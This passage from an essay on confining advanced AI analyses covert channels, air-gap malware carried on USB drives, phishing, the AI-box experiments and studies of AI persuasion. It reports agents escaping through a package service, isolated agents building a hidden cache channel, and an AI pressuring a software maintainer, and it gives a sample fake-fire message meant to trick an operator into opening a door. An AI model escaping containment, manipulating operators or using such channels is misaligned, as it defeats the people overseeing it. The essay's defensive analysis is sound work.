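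An unknown effect could still exist despite the margin, but it could now harm the owner's machine only if it appeared during gentle, ordinary use, and billions of memory chips have been in ordinary use for years. This evidence is limited because ordinary users don't search for the worst possible input, as an attacker would. The rate limit helps, because at ten messages per second an attacker can try only about 320 million messages in a year, less than half a percent of the 69 billion possible. The owner can also test all 69 billion before she connects the machine. The three voting computers add protection, especially if their memory comes from different manufacturers. The owner ends up with a small probability of failure rather than a proof that failure is impossible, much as Cohen did when he restated his claim about the sealed room.

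### The boundary as built

Margins and proofs apply to the machine the designers had in mind, and the real one may have other ways in and out. OpenAI's technical report on the July 2026 incident confirms that the agents got out through the internal service that supplied their software packages. In October, Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's isolated red-team AI agents built a hidden CPU cache channel* reported that isolated agents asked to signal to each other during OpenAI's security tests had done so through shared hardware.

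A package service is a large program that reads requests and has its own network connections, so the boundary includes everything the agents can make that program do. A diagram might show the service only as an arrow marked "packages". Diagrams also show two virtual machines as separate boxes even if they run on the same chip.

Designers can look for such differences by listing everything the two sides of a boundary share, including processors, memory, power supplies and network switches, as well as every program that acts on requests from inside. Somebody then has to check the list against the actual equipment, and check it again after every repair or upgrade. OpenAI could have replaced the package service with an inward diode, but an agent that needed a new package would then have had to wait for a person to copy it across, which would be very inconvenient for researchers who run thousands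 of tests a day.

### Who can accept the restrictions

The restrictions suit machines that do one job for years and don't have to process arbitrary messages from strangers. A railway signal's only necessary input is whether the track is clear, and a satellite can accept messages only from its own ground station. The organisation that coordinates the internet's domain names uses the system's master signing key only about four times a year, on computers with no network connection and in front of witnesses.

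Read-only code is harder to accept when the software changes often. In the 2022 discussion, the participant who had asked about the monitor pointed out that a machine that accepts any future update will, in effect, run any program. The owner can require a signature on each update, but an attacker who steals the signing key can still install anything. Without remote updates, a known flaw stays in each machine until somebody visits to fix it. Such visits are practical for a hundred railway signals but not for a billion phones.

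Web browsers and cloud servers can't work under most of these restrictions, because people use them to run other people's programs. They can still use some, such as a separate module for keys, or a core that runs nothing else while it handles a secret.

Companies that offer AI models to the public have to accept almost any text from their users, so they can't use a fixed message format. But they can limit how much data they send out. If a million people each receive six kilobytes of text a day, the service sends out six gigabytes. With a daily cap of six gigabytes, a thief would need more than five months to copy a terabyte of the model's weights, even if every outgoing byte carried stolen data. But an encryption key is so small that it could get out in a fraction of a second under the same cap.

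A company that wants advice from an AI it doesn't trust could restrict the output much further. Suppose the AI may choose one of four prepared answers once an hour, always at the same minute. It can then send 48 bits a day, so leaking a 256-bit key would take more than five days. But a single two-bit answer might make an operator approve the wrong experiment.

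## Human operators as a channel

Whoever reads an AI's answer has to decide what to do about it, and no copper wall limits that decision. This is the most common objection to premise 4 of the reply from physics, and it goes like this:

1. Engineers can count the bits that reach a person who reads a system's output.
2. What the person does next depends on what the message means to him, so the count doesn't limit his actions.
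3. Somebody has the authority to open every barrier, because nobody could repair or use a machine that had no such person.
4. If the channel can carry even one message that would make him open a barrier, an attacker who finds that message doesn't have to defeat the shielding.

The first three steps are hard to dispute. The fourth is conditional, and physics can't settle whether such a message exists or how hard it would be to find.

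A 100-character sentence contains about 150 bits. If 150 bits of a random 256-bit key leak, the thief still has 2¹⁰⁶ keys to try, which would take more than two trillion years at a trillion guesses per second. But 150 bits are enough to send an operator the message "Fire in rack 4. Suppression has failed. Open the inner door now or Daniel will not get out in time." An operator with a colleague called Daniel might open the door within seconds. Nobody could test every message of this size on a person or a server, but engineers can reset a server between tests, whereas a person remembers the last message.

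People can let an attacker through in three ways. A program inside the machine may persuade or deceive someone who reads its output. An outsider may deceive the staff. Someone may also carry a USB stick, an update or a spare part across the boundary without knowing what is in it.

### What people carry across the gap

The best-known attack on an isolated network didn't depend on persuading anyone. Stuxnet, a worm discovered in 2010, damaged centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant in Natanz, whose control systems had no internet connection. It could spread on USB sticks through a flaw in how Windows displayed shortcuts, so viewing a stick's contents was enough to run the worm. The security company Symantec traced the infections to five organisations in Iran, and contractors probably carried the worm from there into the plant. Stuxnet then changed the speed of the centrifuges while showing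 the operators recordings of normal readings, so they saw no reason to stop the machines.

Another security company, ESET (2021), compared all the publicly known toolkits for attacking air-gapped networks. It counted 17 over about 15 years. All were for spying, and at least one could also do sabotage. All used USB drives to carry data across the gap, and ESET found no confirmed case of an attacker using radio, light, sound or any similar signal instead.

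Most of the toolkits start on a computer with an internet connection. The attackers infect it, often through an email, and when somebody plugs in a USB drive, the malware hides a copy of itself there. An employee carries the drive to the isolated network, where the copy runs because of a flaw in Windows or because the employee opens what looks like a document or an installer. It then saves stolen files to the drive, which the employee carries back. A few toolkits instead rely on an accomplice at the site. About half of all the toolkits can only send data out, so the attackers can't send them new commands once they are inside.

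More than three quarters of the 17 toolkits used malicious shortcuts or files that Windows runs automatically when somebody inserts a drive. Microsoft fixed more than ten critical flaws in how Windows handles shortcuts within a decade, so no single fix solved the problem for long. Banning USB drives would have stopped all the toolkits as built, but staff find the drives convenient. ESET researcher Alexis Dorais-Joncas warned that an air gap doesn't stop attackers from exploiting ["poor employee habits"](ESET).

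ESET's *GoldenJackal APT group, with air-gap-capable tools, targets systems in Europe* (2024) describes a spy group that built two toolkits in five years for breaching air-gapped systems. The group used one against a South Asian embassy in Belarus in 2019 and the other against a European government organisation from May 2022 to March 2024.

In December 2025 the security company Zscaler found another toolkit. *APT37 Adds New Capabilities for Air-Gapped Networks* (Park, 2026) attributes it to a group backed by North Korea. When a user inserts a USB drive into an infected computer, the malware hides the files on the drive and replaces them with shortcuts that have the same names. On the next computer, the user clicks on what looks like their own document and starts the malware. A second program uses a hidden folder on the drive, disguised as the recycle bin, to bring in commands and take out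 results. Park doesn't name an isolated network that the tools reached.

### Why spies rarely need emanations

The lack of known emanation attacks could mean that they work badly outside the laboratory, or that spies had easier options. The second explanation accounts for most of the evidence. An employee who carries a full 64-gigabyte drive out once a week moves an average of 850,000 bits per second, while the power-line malware in *PowerHammer* reached at most 1,000. A covert channel also needs malware inside the machine, and attackers who can get it there on a USB drive can usually take the data out the same way.

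The record is also incomplete, because security companies learn about new malware partly from reports that their products send back, and isolated computers don't send any. ESET identified the 2019 attack on the embassy only while analysing GoldenJackal's later tools. A spy who only recorded a machine's emanations would leave even less evidence.

Intelligence agencies have used emanations when they had no easier way in. In his memoir *Spycatcher*, the former MI5 officer Peter Wright describes how British agents used a hidden microphone to listen to the Egyptian embassy's cipher machine in 1956 and worked out its settings from the sound of its wheels. Emanations are therefore a greater concern for an owner who bans USB drives than for one who allows them.

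The operator of an isolated computer still needs updates and spare parts. In 2020, attackers hid malicious code in a genuine update from the software company SolarWinds, and about 18,000 customers installed it. A customer with an isolated computer could have received the same update on a disc, with a valid signature. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden show that the US National Security Agency intercepted shipments of network equipment and added hidden devices before delivery.

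In *Isolated AI with no chat whatsoever*, a programmer pointed out that even military organisations willing to shoot people have regular security breaches. The man debating the programmer then suggested a lead-lined airlock and a ban on portable electronics, which would let guards limit what people carry.

### Deceiving staff from outside

Phishing means sending messages that appear to come from someone trustworthy, usually to get a password or make the reader open something harmful. In *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (2025), Grant Ho and colleagues sent ten simulated phishing emails over eight months to more than 19,500 employees of a hospital system in San Diego. Fewer than 2 percent clicked on a link to update their email password, but about 30 percent clicked on one about a supposed change to the vacation policy. Training lowered the failure rate by only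 1.7 percent.

The risk depends heavily on how many people have access. If a message fools one person in a hundred, and employees respond independently, it has a more than 99 percent chance of fooling at least one of 500 employees. For a team of five, the chance is about 5 percent.

AI makes convincing messages easy to produce. In a 2024 experiment by Fred Heiding and colleagues with 101 participants, 54 percent clicked on links in emails that an AI had researched and written without help. The rate was the same for emails by human experts and 12 percent for ordinary spam. In 2025, Heiding and the news agency Reuters sent chatbot-written emails to 108 elderly volunteers, and about 11 percent clicked. The results differ too much to give a typical success rate, and neither test measured what a superhuman hacker could do.

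Attackers who fool an employee don't necessarily get in. In 2022, attackers sent text messages to at least 76 Cloudflare employees, and three of them typed their passwords into a fake login page. The attackers still couldn't log in, because Cloudflare also required a hardware key that works only with the genuine site. Employees couldn't give away the secret stored in that key even if they wanted to.

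Suspicion doesn't always protect people. In 2024 an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong doubted an email about a secret payment, but then joined a video call with what looked like his colleagues. They were AI-generated fakes, and he transferred about $25 million.

Patient attackers can also win people's trust over years. Someone using the name Jia Tan began contributing to XZ Utils, a widely used compression program, in 2021. Other accounts, probably run by the same people, complained that its overworked maintainer was too slow, and he made Jia Tan a co-maintainer. In 2024 Jia Tan added a backdoor into servers that used the program. An engineer discovered it after noticing that logins took about half a second longer than usual. In August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that an AI had pressured a software maintainer, who refused to give in.

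### The AI-box experiments

The sceptic in the quiz dialogue insists that a person can always say no to an AI, and the host tells him to look up the AI-box experiments. Yudkowsky ran the first two in 2002, as private text chats with people who doubted that any AI could talk them into releasing it. He played the AI, and the other person played the gatekeeper, who alone could let it out. They had to talk for at least two hours. Both gatekeepers let the AI out, although Yudkowsky had offered to pay the first $10 and the second $20 if they kept it in.

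Yudkowsky wrote down detailed rules after the second game. The AI player can lie, and can threaten or promise anything within the story, but can't offer real money or make real threats. The gatekeeper can resist however he likes, even by dropping out of character, as long as he keeps talking. He has to release the AI deliberately, so the AI player can't win by tricking him into typing the words or by persuading him to accept a blueprint that a real AI could use to escape. Neither player may reveal what they said without the other's consent. Yudkowsky didn't want people to read a transcript and conclude that they would have resisted.

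He later played three more games, against people who offered him thousands of dollars if he could persuade them. He won the first, lost the other two and then stopped. Five games are too few to estimate his success rate precisely. If each game had the same chance of success, his three wins would be consistent with a chance anywhere from about 15 to 95 percent.

Other people have played the AI box game too. *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost* describes a game that the gatekeeper lost. *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)* reports two wins by Tuxedage, one as the gatekeeper and one as the AI.

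Critics object that nobody can check what happened without the transcripts. They suspect Yudkowsky argued that his winning would make people take the dangers of AI more seriously. That would be a reason to lose the game but not to release a real AI. He has said that he used no special trick. A gatekeeper in a game also risks only some money and pride. One gatekeeper who released Yudkowsky still supports confining AI, and suspects that the two who held out cared more about the money. Yudkowsky himself calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence".

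The rules also make the game harder for the AI in some ways. A real AI could use trickery, might have years instead of two hours, and could be much more persuasive than Yudkowsky. It might also get many attempts. If it had a 1 percent chance of getting out per conversation, a hundred independent conversations would give it a 63 percent chance. The games are decent evidence that some people who feel sure they would refuse can change their minds within hours, but don't show how common such people are.

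### Measuring persuasion

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with skilled human persuaders in nearly 19,000 conversations. In the main experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100. They then chatted by text, typically for 14 minutes, with a person or an AI that argued for the proposal, and rated it again. Nobody told them whether their partner was a person or an AI. The researchers compared their ratings with those of people who had chatted with an AI about something unrelated.

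The 56 elite debaters included four world champions. They chose the topics, spent about eight hours on paid research, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Afterwards, 43 of them returned for eight hours of coaching, where they could practise against the AI and see what it would have said in their place.

| Human persuaders | Points by which they raised agreement | Additional points for AI |
|---|---|---|
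| Randomly chosen people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI's main advantage seems to have been how much it wrote. Its messages averaged 294 words and arrived almost immediately, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters.

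This shows that limiting a permitted channel can make an AI less persuasive, but by much less than it cuts the amount of text. The restricted AI wrote less than a fifth as many words per message and still had about 70 percent of the full effect. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted its effect well, and inaccurate claims worked about as well as accurate ones. Participants were hardly more likely to suspect a partner of making things up when more of its claims were false. An operator reading an AI's technical advice would have the same trouble noticing false claims unless somebody checked the advice.

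In a separate experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with an unrelated chat, talking to canvassers from a firm that used to raise money for the charity increased donations by an average of 6.6 pence, and talking to an AI increased them by an average of 21.3 pence.

Opening a sealed machine against orders is a much more serious act than agreeing with a policy or giving away part of a pound. The participants also had no reason to treat their partner as an enemy. Even so, about half of those who initially opposed a proposal still didn't support it after talking to the AI. Among people whom the researchers contacted again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. That decline would offer little protection if an attack needed only one bad decision from the operator, on the day of the conversation.

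Longer relationships may have stronger effects. *How will AIs be able to affect us if they’re digital?* reports that when OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, a model known for flattering its users, the number of people who demanded it back surprised some of the company's researchers. OpenAI soon restored it for paying customers. The model's users helped reverse a decision to switch it off, though nobody claims that the model planned this.

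### Restrictions on operators

Owners can't physically limit what an operator might do, but they can limit what he reads and what he can do alone. The simplest restriction is to allow the AI only yes-or-no answers. Over 20 questions, it can then give one of about a million sequences of answers, and it can't add a plea or a bribe.

Even if an AI can only answer yes or no, a curious operator could ask it to spell out a message. Five answers are enough to pick a letter, so he could get a 100-character message with 500 questions. Somebody else should therefore fix the questions in advance, decide what the staff will do after each answer, and make sure that neither answer can lead to disaster. These restrictions rule out most of what people want from a very intelligent AI, including explanations, new designs and warnings about problems they hadn't thought of.

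Another option is to require several people to agree, as the US Air Force does with the officers who launch its nuclear missiles. If an AI has a 10 percent chance of persuading each of three people, and their decisions are independent, it has a 0.1 percent chance of persuading all three. But some arguments might convince everyone. If there is a 5 percent chance that the AI has one, the total risk is about 5.1 percent, and adding more people can't bring it below 5 percent.

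Committee members would be less likely to make the same mistakes if they were kept apart and only some of them read the AI's own words. Yudkowsky proposed several committee versions of his AI-box game but left it to others to try them. Requiring every member's approval also blocks more good proposals. If each of three members independently rejects a fifth of the good proposals, only about half will pass.

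The owner can also give the job of reading the AI's output to people who can't release it. A persuaded reader then has to persuade somebody else, who hears the argument second-hand and can ask why the reader changed his mind. But people without official authority may still have physical access. Yudkowsky notes that under lax security, an AI might escape by persuading a night janitor with a mobile phone. For the AI's advice to be useful, somebody with authority also has to act on it eventually, and if he sees only a short summary, he may miss details he needs.

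Banning live conversation prevents the AI from adjusting its argument to the reader's reactions. The AI writes one report, and people read it after the program has stopped. A 2025 study in *Science* by Hackenburg and others found that AI conversations were 41 to 52 percent more persuasive than a single written message, so a report would keep about two thirds of a conversation's persuasive effect. But readers can't ask about an unclear passage without starting another session.

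Some participants in the thread about isolated AI suggested freezing the program and inspecting its memory instead of letting it write anything. Others replied that the program could leave a message in its memory for whoever looked. If it knew nothing about its readers, it would have to guess what to write, and its first failed attempt might get it shut down. But programmers normally test and correct an AI many times before it is finished, so it may have dealt with people long before anyone isolates it.

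Cohen's operator can talk to BoMAI freely, but he stays locked in with it until the episode ends. Confinement only delays his acting on what he has heard, so an AI with longer-term goals than BoMAI's could give him instructions to follow the next day. He can still get most of the benefit of conversation, but each room serves only one person at a time, and nobody outside can help him or check the AI's claims until he leaves.

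### Can people just say no?

In the quiz dialogue, the old hand argues that the sceptic's stubbornness would not protect him. A superintelligence would study his brain as a system of parts and search for inputs that produce the result it wants. It could also use his confidence by encouraging him to believe he can safely talk to it for as long as he likes.

Some evidence suggests that unusual inputs can disrupt a brain directly. In 1997, flashing lights in an episode of the cartoon *Pokémon* sent more than 600 Japanese viewers to hospital, many of them with seizures. A screen that shows only plain text prevents that kind of attack. But making people ill is much easier than making them carry out a plan, and no experiment has come close to finding a text that would make an arbitrary reader do whatever its writer wants.

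An attack on a person is harder to rehearse than an attack on a computer, because the attacker can practise on an identical processor but not on a copy of a particular operator. Still, an AI that has talked to millions of people may know what works on most of them, and it might need only one careless member of staff.

When people know what the AI wants and have good reason to refuse, they probably resist better than the old hand suggests. Two gatekeepers with money at stake held out against Yudkowsky, and the software maintainer refused to give in to pressure. Attacks got past people most easily when no one had to make a decision about security. The employees who opened files on infected USB drives thought they were doing ordinary work, and SolarWinds customers were following good advice when they installed an update.

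Designers can reduce such mistakes by making dangerous actions look dangerous. If connecting anything to the machine takes two keys and sets off an alarm, an operator can't do it thinking he is just opening a document. But a false fire warning could still persuade him to use his key.
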